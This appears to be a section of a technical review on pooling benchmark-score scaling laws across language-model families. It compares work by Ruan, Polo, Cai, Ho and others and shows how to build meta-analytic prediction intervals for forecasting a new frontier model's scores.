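For loss, the evidence suggested that exponents vary little between model families and coefficients vary a lot. Researchers usually model benchmark scores in a similar way, with a slope for how fast a family's performance rises with compute and an intercept for the level it starts from. They agree that intercepts differ between families. It is less clear whether slopes also differ, which matters for forecasting because errors in the slope grow with extrapolation.

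### Why scores are harder to pool than loss

A score can't exceed 100%, and on a multiple-choice test even a model that knows nothing will guess some answers correctly. An S-shaped curve handles both limits:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a + b log C)

Here C is training compute, a is the intercept and b is the slope. The floor g is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The sum a + b log C represents underlying ability, which has no floor or ceiling.

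Suppose ten times the compute always raises this ability by one unit. On a four-option test, a weak model then improves from 28.6% to 33.9%, an average one from 62.5% to 79.8%, and a strong one from 91.1% to 96.4%. The slope is the same for all three, but an analyst who pooled the raw gains would find a large difference between models.

Scores near the floor also contain little information about ability. With 1,000 questions, sampling alone gives a score a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That equals 0.08 units of ability at a score of 62.5%, but 0.42 units at 28.6%, where the curve is much flatter. The slope for a family of small models may therefore be almost impossible to estimate.

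Scores on single tasks can also change abruptly. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95%, 60%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones.

Finally, a score depends on how the tester asks the questions. Laboratories may use different prompts, numbers of worked examples or software around the model. Public leaderboards avoid much of this problem by testing every model the same way, which is why most of the pooled analyses use them.

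### A separate slope for each family

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, propose that a few general capabilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks. Their model has two parts:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

score = σ(w · S + c)

S is a short list of capability measures. Each family f has its own slope θ_f and intercept ν_f. The weights w and the constant c differ between tasks but are the same for all families.

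To find the capabilities, they collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first combination, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

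Within each family, the first measure rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slopes, however, differ greatly.

| Family | Rise in general capability per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.38 |
| Qwen | 0.32 |
| Falcon | 0.29 |
| StarCoder | 0.19 |
| Pythia, BLOOM, GPT-Neo/J | 0.17 each |
| XGLM | 0.16 |
| OPT | 0.13 |

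The twelve slopes have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If all of this spread reflected real differences in slope, τ would be about half the average slope, and a common slope would be a poor assumption.

But some of the spread probably comes from the scale used to measure capability. Ruan and colleagues calculate their capability measures from raw scores, without first removing the S-shape. The six flattest families consist mostly of models trained with less than about 10^23 FLOP, many of which would score near the floor on hard tests. These families would have flat slopes on this scale even if their underlying abilities rose as fast as Llama 2's. Scores near the floor can't easily explain the differences among the six steeper families, whose slopes still vary by a factor of two.

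For compute, this model is at level 1 of the four, since each family needs its own slope and intercept. Families share only the link from capabilities to scores. Once a language model exists, someone can test it on a few simple benchmarks and use that link to predict its results on harder ones, even if its developer has never disclosed its compute. Predicting the scores of a language model that nobody has trained is harder, because the forecaster needs the family's slope, and most families have only three to five models from which to estimate it.

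### One slope for all families

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, regard that model as too flexible and an earlier one by David Owen as too rigid. Owen's best-performing models use one intercept and one slope per benchmark for all families, which is level 3 sharing. *Sloth* takes a middle course:

skill k of a model in family i = α_ik + β_k · x

x = (log N, log D, log N × log D)

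N and D are parameters and training tokens. Each family has its own intercept α_ik, but all families share the slopes β_k, which is level 2 sharing. Each benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of the skills, passed through an S-shaped curve that the researchers can fix in advance or estimate.

Polo and colleagues borrowed the formula for skills from economics, where it describes how firms turn labour and capital into output. The intercept represents efficiency for a firm, and for a model family it includes everything the formula leaves out, such as data quality and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. If all families share the same slopes, a forecaster needs only one tested model from a new family. Subtracting β · x from that model's skill gives the intercept, and the formula then predicts the skill at any other size.

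The dataset covers 30 model families and 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models on the same questions. If a raw model and its assistant version count as separate families, there are 53.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, turn this into a full statistical model. Their equation has the same form,

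θ = α_family + βᵀx

but the intercepts are now random draws from a normal distribution. Each score varies around its predicted value according to a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. The guessing rate is fixed in advance. The data comprise 285 models from 170 families, and 98 of the models appear on both versions of the leaderboard, which links the two sets of benchmarks.

They chose four skills and tied each to one benchmark that measures only that skill. The table gives the estimated slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

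| Skill (benchmark) | Log parameters | Log tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) |
| Logic and language puzzles (BBH) | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) |

The slopes are expressed in standard deviations of the family intercepts, so they can be compared directly with the differences between families. For mathematics, raising a family's intercept by one standard deviation improves scores about as much as using five times the compute, if parameters and tokens grow together from 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The figure is similar for common sense and the logic puzzles, but about 16 times for following instructions, which depends heavily on training after the main run. A forecaster who knows only a family's size and data could easily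 misjudge its mathematics score by the equivalent of a 25-fold difference in compute.

### A meta-regression turned around

Cai and colleagues' method is very close to a random-effects meta-regression. Each model family corresponds to a study, its intercept to the study's random effect, and the variance of the intercepts to τ². The covariates are parameters and tokens. The intercepts are also correlated across skills. Families that do well on logic puzzles tend to do well in mathematics, with a correlation above 0.5, so a result on one test improves the estimate for another.

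However, Cai and colleagues draw the baselines from a common distribution and keep the effect of scale identical in every family. Mawdsley and colleagues' drug model instead gives each migraine trial its own unconstrained baseline and lets the effect of dose vary from trial to trial. Cai and colleagues list family-specific slopes as future work. Without those slopes, their model can't estimate how much the effect of scale varies between families, which is the heterogeneity that matters most in a long extrapolation.

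Mawdsley and colleagues advised against drawing baselines from a common distribution because it can bias the estimated effects, and that risk applies here. The 170 families average only 1.7 models each. A family with one model provides no information about the slope on its own, so the estimates rely partly on comparisons between families. The regression also assumes that intercepts are unrelated to scale, so it is open to ecological bias if laboratories with more compute have better training recipes.

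This bias may especially affect the slope for tokens, because many families use the same amount of training text for all their model sizes. The strong link between tokens and mathematics might partly arise because newer families were trained on more text, and probably on better mathematical text too. *Sloth* is less exposed to this bias because it estimates each intercept freely, but it has to estimate far more intercepts.

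The 170 model families aren't independent, because Cai and colleagues count every fine-tuned version as a new family. Dozens are versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen2. Separating them was reasonable, since the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. But a distribution estimated from many versions of the same three models may be a poor guide to a new family from another laboratory.

### Prediction errors and intervals

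To compare methods, Cai and colleagues predicted the scores of withheld models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The table shows the average absolute error over all 12 benchmarks.

| Model of the scores | Intercept | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Same for all families | 14.2 |
| Parameters, tokens and their interaction | Same for all families | 11.0 |
| Compute | Separate for each family | 4.8 |
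| Parameters, tokens and their interaction | Separate for each family | 6.1 |
| *Sloth*, best of eight versions | Separate for each family | 5.9 |
| Cai and colleagues, best of four versions | Random | 7.1 |

Adding a family intercept to the compute-only model cuts its error by two thirds, which is strong evidence against level 3, a single curve for all models. The simplest model with an intercept did best. Cai and colleagues describe their method as slightly worse than this baseline, but its error is almost 50% higher. They argue that it makes up for this by being easier to interpret and by providing intervals.

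It isn't entirely clear what data each method was given. Cai and colleagues write that they excluded the test models' families from the training data, but estimating a family's intercept requires data from at least one of its models. In their main experiment, they kept smaller models from each family in the training data. If they did the same here, the task was to extend a known family to larger models, often with four to ten times as many parameters. Other families already included models that large, so the test involved little extrapolation beyond the range of the full dataset.

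The table doesn't test whether model families share a slope, because none of the methods fits a separate slope for each family. A moderately wrong slope would cause only limited error over a tenfold increase in compute.

The intervals are the main advance over earlier work, which gave only point predictions. Cai and colleagues report that nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals for ten withheld models contained the observed score. They give no exact count and no comparison with rival intervals, so readers can't tell whether the intervals are about right or too wide. The intervals are fairly narrow except on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories), where scores are only loosely related to model size.

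Nearly all of the intervals' width comes from the scatter of individual scores around the curve rather than from uncertainty about the curve itself. That is plausible for a model similar to those in the data. But the calculation assumes that all families share one slope, so the intervals don't account for any differences in slope between families.

Simulation results are more mixed. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes contained the true value between 91% and 100% of the time. For some benchmark-specific constants, coverage fell as the number of families grew, in the worst case from 90% with 100 families to 53% with 200. More data should not make an interval less reliable, so the estimates of these constants are probably biased. Cai and colleagues suggest that computational difficulties may be responsible. The simulations also assumed that all families share a common slope, so they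 can't show what happens when slopes differ.

### Putting all benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, sometimes within months. A forecast for a frontier model therefore needs a response scale that outlasts any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, construct one from this equation:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

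In this equation, C_m is the model's capability, not its compute. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Psychologists use similar equations to compare students who took different exams.

Two models can be compared without any shared tests, as long as a chain of tests and other models connects them. Network meta-analysis uses the same principle to compare drugs through placebo. The data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The research group Epoch AI applies the method to continually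 updated data, with different units, in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

A single number per model fits most results fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It doesn't capture specialization. Claude models do better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one about recognizing places in images, where Gemini models do better than predicted. The equation also doesn't account for guessing, and the newest benchmarks may look harder than they are because few models have done well on them.

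Laboratories might inflate their models' estimated capabilities by training for well-known benchmarks. To check this, Ho and colleagues compared estimates from benchmarks whose results frontier laboratories had published with estimates from other benchmarks. The first set of estimates was 0.12 units higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The index doesn't use compute at all, so Ho and colleagues could estimate the effect of compute in a second step. Within a family, they fit

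C_m = k log F_m + b

where F_m is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. They had enough data for three families, with four models each. The slope k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. At the average slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units.

The first two slopes differ by about 11%, whereas Ruan and colleagues' slopes for the same two families differ by 37%. The benchmarks are different, but the smaller gap fits the suspicion that raw scores exaggerate the differences between families. The LLaMA 3.1 slope is a problem for the common-slope assumption. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain it and trusted it less than the others, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

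Small differences in the slope k greatly change the estimated compute needed for a given gain in capability. Matching the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through compute alone would take about 190 times as much compute if k is 0.20, and about 6,300 times as much if k is 0.12.

The same problem affects the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Ho and colleagues define as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the intercept b of frontier models rises by Δb a year, the required compute falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) each year.

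| Family that supplies k | k | Δb per year | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

The central estimate is about 6× a year. The overall range of 1× to 50× covers the intervals of all three families, so it isn't a 95% interval for the average. With a range this wide, we can conclude little about efficiency without knowing whether the families share a slope.

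When Ho and colleagues ignored model families and fitted one line to all models with known compute, the slope rose to 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). They expected this because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes the effect of both. The bias is about 30% of the average within-family slope. A forecaster who used 0.22 and added an allowance for better methods would count part of the progress twice.

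Better methods account for a large share of the progress. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 of this to the rising intercept. A forecaster who knew the exact common slope and the compute of next year's models would still need another way to predict more than half of the improvement.

### How much do data and design explain?

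The obvious way to predict an intercept in a meta-regression is to use covariates. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* with 92 open models from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architecture and the makeup of its training text, such as the shares of web pages, books and computer code. Many developers don't publish this makeup, so they also estimated it by having each model write freely and using another model to classify the output. For web content, the estimated shares correlated closely with the documented ones (r = 0.92).

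They then trained decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks, with and without the extra features.

| Benchmark | Error with parameters and tokens (points) | Error with all features (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
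| MMLU (exam questions, with five examples) | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |

The extra features helped on every benchmark, with the reduction ranging from 3% to 28%, but parameter and token counts contributed most to the predictions. The makeup of the data mattered more than architectural details. Models trained on a higher share of code tended to be better at programming and worse at language understanding, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two. Liu and colleagues trained several small models to check this, and the results mostly agreed.

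These gains look small compared with the two-thirds reduction from family intercepts, which suggests that the recorded features capture only part of why some families perform better than others. But the comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues don't say whether they kept each family together when they split the models into training and test sets. If they didn't, a decision tree could identify a family from its exact number of training tokens, so the predictions from parameters and tokens may already contain some family information.

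Liu and colleagues also checked for publication bias with a method from medical meta-analysis. If researchers mostly notice a design choice when it appears to work, noisy results will tend to show larger benefits than precise ones. The team regressed the estimated benefits of several architectural choices on their standard errors, and used the fit to estimate the benefit a perfectly precise result would show. The corrected benefits were small, at most about 3 points. The check can't detect models that performed badly and were never released.

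Decision trees can't extrapolate, which is their main limitation for forecasting frontier models' scores. They predict roughly the same score for a model far beyond the data as for the largest models within it. Their results can help researchers choose covariates for a pooled curve, but fitting the curve requires another method.

### The case against pooling scores

All these models assume that performance rises smoothly with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues by how scores changed as the language models' loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to predict or showed no trend.

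If this is typical, a common slope is the wrong assumption for most single tasks. Random effects can allow for different slopes, but not for a curve that reverses or suddenly jumps once it is past the observed range.

Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between models. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting their benchmark scores against their loss on either C4 or computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with one choice of text and clearly different curves with the other.

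Gadre and colleagues' study shared ten tasks with another by Magnusson and colleagues, and the trends differed on three of them. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in the other, and the studies used different numbers of answer options for this test. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in only one study. MMLU scores rose in both, but the trends differed greatly in shape and noisiness.

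Some of this evidence is less damaging to pooling than it first appears. Lourie and colleagues measure scale by loss, not compute. The reversal on CoQA came from changing the text used to measure loss, which moves the models along the horizontal axis. A model's compute doesn't depend on the choice of test text, so this reversal can't occur when compute is the dose. Lourie and colleagues also attribute the missing BoolQ trend to the narrow range of models in that study, none of which had more than 1 billion parameters.

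The 39% figure is harder to dismiss because the tasks include well-known ones, although it comes from one collection of models and tasks and the share could be higher or lower elsewhere. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one. They also allow that better measurement methods may eventually solve the problem.

### Replies, and what families share

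*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work on how benchmark performance is measured and concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity in scores but don't remove it. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers, for instance, can turn a sudden jump into a gradual rise. The paper also points to evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, provided the training data stay the same. This helps when comparing models within a family, but not much when comparing models from different laboratories, whose data differ.

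Ruan and colleagues also argue that some jumps look sudden only because a typical study has too few models. When they placed many families on their shared capability scale, several supposedly abrupt abilities followed a smooth S-curve, which they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This suggests that some sudden jumps may be predictable, but it doesn't help with tasks on which larger models do worse.

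Lourie and colleagues show that many individual tasks are unpredictable. The strongest reply is probably that pooled analyses don't depend on single tasks. If one general capability explains nearly 80% of the variation across eight benchmarks, much of a single task's irregularity should average out. Ruan, Polo, Cai, Ho and their colleagues show that combinations of popular benchmarks are much more regular, so the studies in this section conflict less than they seem to.

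However, the choice of benchmarks makes the pooled models look better than they are. Leaderboards tend to use tests that separate strong language models from weak ones, and tests on which larger models do worse are unlikely to become popular. Even among the 12 leaderboard benchmarks, scores on GPQA and MuSR are only loosely related to model size. Liu and colleagues also found that scores on another of the 12, TruthfulQA, seemed to fall and then rise with scale.

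Level 3 clearly fails, because ignoring families roughly triples the prediction error. Level 2 is a good working approximation for predicting combined scores or skills when a known family is extended to about ten times the compute, but it becomes risky over longer extrapolations. With a hundred times the compute, the LLaMA 2 slope implies a gain of 0.92 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, and the LLaMA 3.1 slope implies 0.55. The difference equals about eight months of frontier progress at the recent rate.

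The most defensible choice is therefore level 4 for both the intercept and the slope. Cai and colleagues used a random intercept, and Hardy and colleagues let the effect of model size vary with architecture and contributor in their leaderboard regression. A forecaster would need to combine the two approaches and fit the combined regression to families with several sizes each, since families with only one language model contain no direct information about how much slopes vary. Until someone does this, a reasonable compromise is to take the average slope from within families, estimate the intercept from at least one tested member of the new family, and widen the interval to allow for slopes as different as those of LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1.

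## How wide is a pooled forecast for a new frontier model?

A forecaster can use how much families differ in intercept and slope, and how far the forecast lies from the data, to calculate how much to widen the interval.

### The variance of a forecast

Let y be a model's benchmark score on the logit scale, that is, the log-odds of a right answer. A score of 50% is 0 on this scale, 73% is 1 and 95% is about 3. Let d be the distance from a reference level of compute, in factors of ten. A model in a new family then has

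y = a + b × d + e

where a is the family's intercept, b is its slope and e is the scatter of a single model around its family's line. Across families, a and b have standard deviations τ_a and τ_b and covariance τ_ab. The scatter e has standard deviation s.

The forecast is the estimated average curve at distance d. It can miss because the new family starts higher or lower than average, because its slope differs from the average, because the model strays from its family's line, or because the analyst has misjudged the average curve. An error in the slope counts d times. The new family's intercept and slope may be correlated with each other, but the other errors are independent, so the variances add up:

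V(d) = τ_a² + d² × τ_b² + 2d × τ_ab + s² + SE(d)²

*Measuring the statistical validity of summary meta‐analysis and meta‐regression results* (Willis and Riley, 2017) uses a standard random-effects meta-regression, in which each study has one deviation from the regression line. Letting the slope also vary between studies adds the two terms containing τ_b² and τ_ab.

SE(d) is the standard error of the average curve. If the analyst has k families and knows each family's line precisely, then

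SE(d)² = (τ_a² + d² × τ_b² + 2d × τ_ab) / k

This is the only part of the variance that shrinks as families are added.

Differences in slope dominate far from the data because their contribution to the forecast variance grows with the square of d, the distance from the reference compute on a log scale. Going from ten to a thousand times the reference compute triples d, which multiplies the slope's contribution by nine and leaves the intercept's unchanged. If the slope and intercept are uncorrelated, the slope term overtakes the intercept term at d = τ_a / τ_b.

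The covariance depends on where the analyst puts the reference point. An analyst who sets the covariance to zero is assuming that families are most alike at the reference level of compute, which is a strong assumption if nobody has checked it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The average family scores 50% at 10^23 FLOP and gains 0.9 logits for every tenfold increase in compute. The intercept and slope vary independently between families, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. Individual models scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of 0.2. The forecast is for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is three tenfold increases above 10^23 (d = 3).

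These values are not extreme. The slope's standard deviation is 22% of its mean, and the three LLaMA slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated have a spread of about 25%. One standard deviation of the intercept is equivalent to a 3.6-fold change in compute, compared with about a fivefold change for mathematics in Cai and colleagues' analysis.

The central forecast is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 logits, or 94%. The table shows how to calculate a 95% interval for a new family using the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

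| Step | 5 families | 40 families |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept variance, 0.5² | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slope variance, 3² × 0.2² | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Scatter of single models, 0.2² | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty in the average curve, 0.61 / k | 0.122 | 0.015 |
| Total variance | 0.772 | 0.665 |
| Standard deviation | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| t multiplier | 3.18 | 2.02 |
| Interval in logits | −0.10 to 5.50 | 1.05 to 4.35 |
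| Interval as a score | 48% to 99.6% | 74% to 99% |

The interval for the average curve uses only the fourth row. With five families, the standard error is √0.122 = 0.349, and the interval runs from 83% to 98%. With 40 families, it narrows to between 92% and 95%.

Collecting more families would hardly narrow the interval for a new one. With unlimited families, the interval would run from 75% to 99%, almost the same as with 40.

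The covariance matters more. If families that start higher also improve faster, with a correlation of 0.5, the 40-family interval widens to between 67% and 99%. If they improve more slowly, with a correlation of −0.5, it narrows to between 82% and 98%.

### What a few results from the new family add

Suppose the forecaster also knows that the new family scores exactly 50% at 10^23 FLOP. The intercept variance then disappears, but this result gives no information about the slope, because the two are independent in the example. With 40 families, the remaining variance is

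0.36 + 0.04 + 0.36 / 40 = 0.409

and the interval runs from 80% to 98%. Removing all doubt about the starting level raises the lower end by only six points.

In practice the 50% would come from a single model, which may lie above or below its family's line. The usual remedy is shrinkage towards the average, as in the triptan analysis. Here the observed score would get 86% of the weight, and the interval would be 79% to 98%. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) explains how to calculate such intervals. In the paper's simulations, the intervals contained the true value much too rarely when the variance between studies was small but not negligible.

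Several small models are more useful than one because they also reveal the slope. Suppose the laboratory trains five, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP. Together they use about 0.15% of the compute of the planned model. A line through their scores, without any other families, predicts the large model with a standard deviation of

√(0.2² × (1/5 + 4²/2.5) + 0.2²) = 0.55

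The 4 is the distance from the middle of the five runs to the forecast, and the 2.5 measures how spread out the runs are. If these runs also give a forecast of 94%, the interval is 83% to 98%, slightly narrower than the interval from 40 other families and one exact score. Combining the five runs with the 40 families reduces the standard deviation to 0.47 and narrows the interval to between 85% and 97%, so the pool still helps, but less than the new family's own runs do.

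The largest and smallest of these runs need the most care. *Small-Scale Experiments* treats an extrapolated value as a weighted sum of the observations and shows that errors at the ends of the fitted range change that value the most. In this example, an error of 0.1 logits in the largest run moves the forecast by 0.18, while the same error in the middle run moves it by 0.02.

### How reliable is the interval itself?

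The calculation treats the standard deviations as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them. The true standard deviation between families at 10^26 FLOP is √0.61 = 0.78. With five families, the estimate would fall between 0.27 and 1.30 in 95% of samples. An analyst would report an interval of 83% to 98% with the lowest of those estimates and 13% to 99.9% with the highest. With 40 families, the estimate would usually fall between 0.61 and 0.95.

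The t distribution is meant to allow for this uncertainty. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification, and training slides from Cochrane (2010), an organization that sets standards for medical reviews, describe using k − 2 degrees of freedom as a debatable compromise. This choice matters when there are few families. Using k − 1 would raise the lower end of the five-family interval from 48% to 56%. With three families, k − 2 gives a multiplier of 12.7, and the interval covers practically every possible score.

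*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines a 95% prediction interval as one whose expected coverage over many repeated analyses is 95%, so even a well-designed method can produce a particular interval that covers much less. The narrow interval above, from the analyst with the low estimate, would contain a new model's score only about 84% of the time, even if its centre were correct.

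Newer methods account for uncertainty about heterogeneity throughout the calculation. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) found in simulations that their 95% intervals typically reached the right coverage with more than three studies, while versions that ignored this uncertainty typically did not. Chatfield and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for τ next to the prediction interval, which would make the five-family problem visible.

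All of these intervals also depend on the scale. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* stresses that predictions rely on true performance being normally distributed between studies on the scale analysed. Converting the 40-family standard deviation directly into percentage points would give an interval of 84% to 103%, with an impossible upper limit and a lower limit that is too optimistic. The logit scale avoids impossible scores, but it doesn't guarantee that families are normally distributed, and five or even 40 families are too few to check the tails.

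### The wrong curve

So far the example has assumed that scores rise along a straight line in logits. If the true relationship is curved, the interval is centred in the wrong place, and adding families with the same range of compute won't reveal the error.

In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) tested whether a more flexible formula is safer, using the Pythia models. They fitted three formulas to the losses of the five smallest models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and predicted the losses of the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. They repeated the test on versions of the models trained on text without duplicates.

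| Fitted terms | Error on the small models | Error on the large models | Error on the large models, text without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (power law without irreducible loss) | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| 3 (power law with irreducible loss) | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| 5 (two further power-law corrections) | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

More complex formulas fit the small models better, but as complexity increased, the error on the large models first fell and then rose. The simplest formula failed because it has no term for irreducible loss, so its predicted loss fell too fast as models grew. For the 12-billion-parameter model, its prediction was 0.50 too low.

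The five-term formula failed for a different reason. Its power-law terms have nearly the same shape over a narrow range of sizes, so the fit cannot separate their contributions to the improvement. Zhao and Ren measured this with the condition number, which indicates how strongly a fit can amplify small errors in the data. It was 32 for the three-term formula and about 98,000 for the five-term one. They suggest using it to choose a formula before any large model exists. This is sensible, but fitting five terms to five models is an extreme case, and three formulas tested on one model family are weak evidence for a general rule.

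Extra parameters can help when there are enough runs to estimate them. Zhao and Ren fitted formulas to 205 smaller runs from the reconstructed Chinchilla data and used them to predict 23 larger runs with low losses. A quadratic surface with six coefficients had an error of 0.79%, compared with 1.34% for the usual five-parameter formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* proposes an eight-parameter formula that had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. Its additional terms represent known limits, such as the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

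The number of parameters in a scaling formula is, on its own, a poor guide to the formula's accuracy. *Skaling* fitted formulas to low-compute runs, then tested them on 112 high-compute Farseer runs. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's, and was also more accurate than a formula with far more parameters.

### Breaks that the data may not contain

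A broken scaling law is a power law whose exponent changes at one or more points. With one break, it is

L = E + B × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x^c₁ / h)^(1/f))^(−f)

Here x is compute or another measure of scale. The reducible loss falls with exponent c₀ well below the break and c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant h sets where the break occurs, and the positive constant f sets how gradual it is. Each further break adds three parameters.

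Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend this to several inputs at once, such as parameters, data, training steps and learning rate. Their formula also sets limits on the best and worst performance and lets performance worsen through overfitting or a badly chosen learning rate. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with earlier formulas across varied tasks.

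Formulas that allow breaks help a pooled forecast mainly because they can describe curves that a single power law cannot. A break in one model family could also give an analyst reason to expect one in another. However, a sharp break far above the largest observed model leaves almost no trace in the data, so no formula can locate it from those runs, and a flexible one may fit a false break to noise.

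In the worked example, suppose the slope halves from 0.9 to 0.45 at 10^24.5 FLOP and all the available data stop at 10^24. The central forecast for 10^26 should then be 88%, but an analyst who extends the straight line will still get 94%. The analyst can allow for this by giving each curve a probability and adding the variance between their forecasts to V(d). If the straight and bent curves are equally likely, the added variance is 0.11, and the approximate 40-family interval becomes 64% to 98%. Equal probabilities are a judgement, but so is using only the straight line, which gives the bend a probability of zero.

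The forecast remains ambiguous even with the right formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the Chinchilla formula to runs from four published scaling studies. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well, and compared their forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the study.

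Part of this range came from imperfect fitting, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the best achievable. But better fitting would not eliminate the problem, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves in an artificial dataset that were within 1% of the best fit yet implied a 75-fold difference in compute. They therefore recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from nearly optimal fits. That range helps detect fragile forecasts, but it has no stated probability, so a forecaster can't read it as a 95% interval.

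Analysts can sometimes reduce the ambiguity by estimating a formula in stages. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) fits a seven-parameter formula to 100 training configurations and still warns of the same ambiguity. It first estimates one exponent from runs in which only one kind of data varied, then uses that estimate to constrain the full fit. Pooled exponents from other families could constrain a fit in the same way.

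### How many covariates can a few families support?

Covariates can narrow the forecast interval by explaining why model families differ. But a feature such as data quality usually varies between families and not within them, so a hundred models from five families provide only five values of it. The number of families therefore limits how many covariates an analyst can use.

A common rule of thumb is to have about ten studies per covariate, so five families would support no covariates and 40 would support four. The rule is only a rough warning. *Consensus-based recommendations for investigating clinical heterogeneity in systematic reviews* points out that it comes from regressions on individual patients and that nobody had tested it for meta-regression.

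The worked example shows the trade-off more directly. Suppose three covariates really do explain half the variance between families, reducing it from 0.61 to 0.305. Each also adds a coefficient to estimate and uses up one degree of freedom. For a new family with fairly typical features, the intervals are:

| Families | No covariates | Three useful covariates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65% to 99% | 61% to 99% |
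| 40 | 74% to 99% | 81% to 98% |

The covariates narrow the interval when there are 40 families but widen it slightly when there are eight. Even though they are the right covariates, estimating their effects from so few families adds more uncertainty than they remove. The interval for a frontier model would be wider than the table suggests, because the model's features are likely to lie at or beyond the edge of the data.

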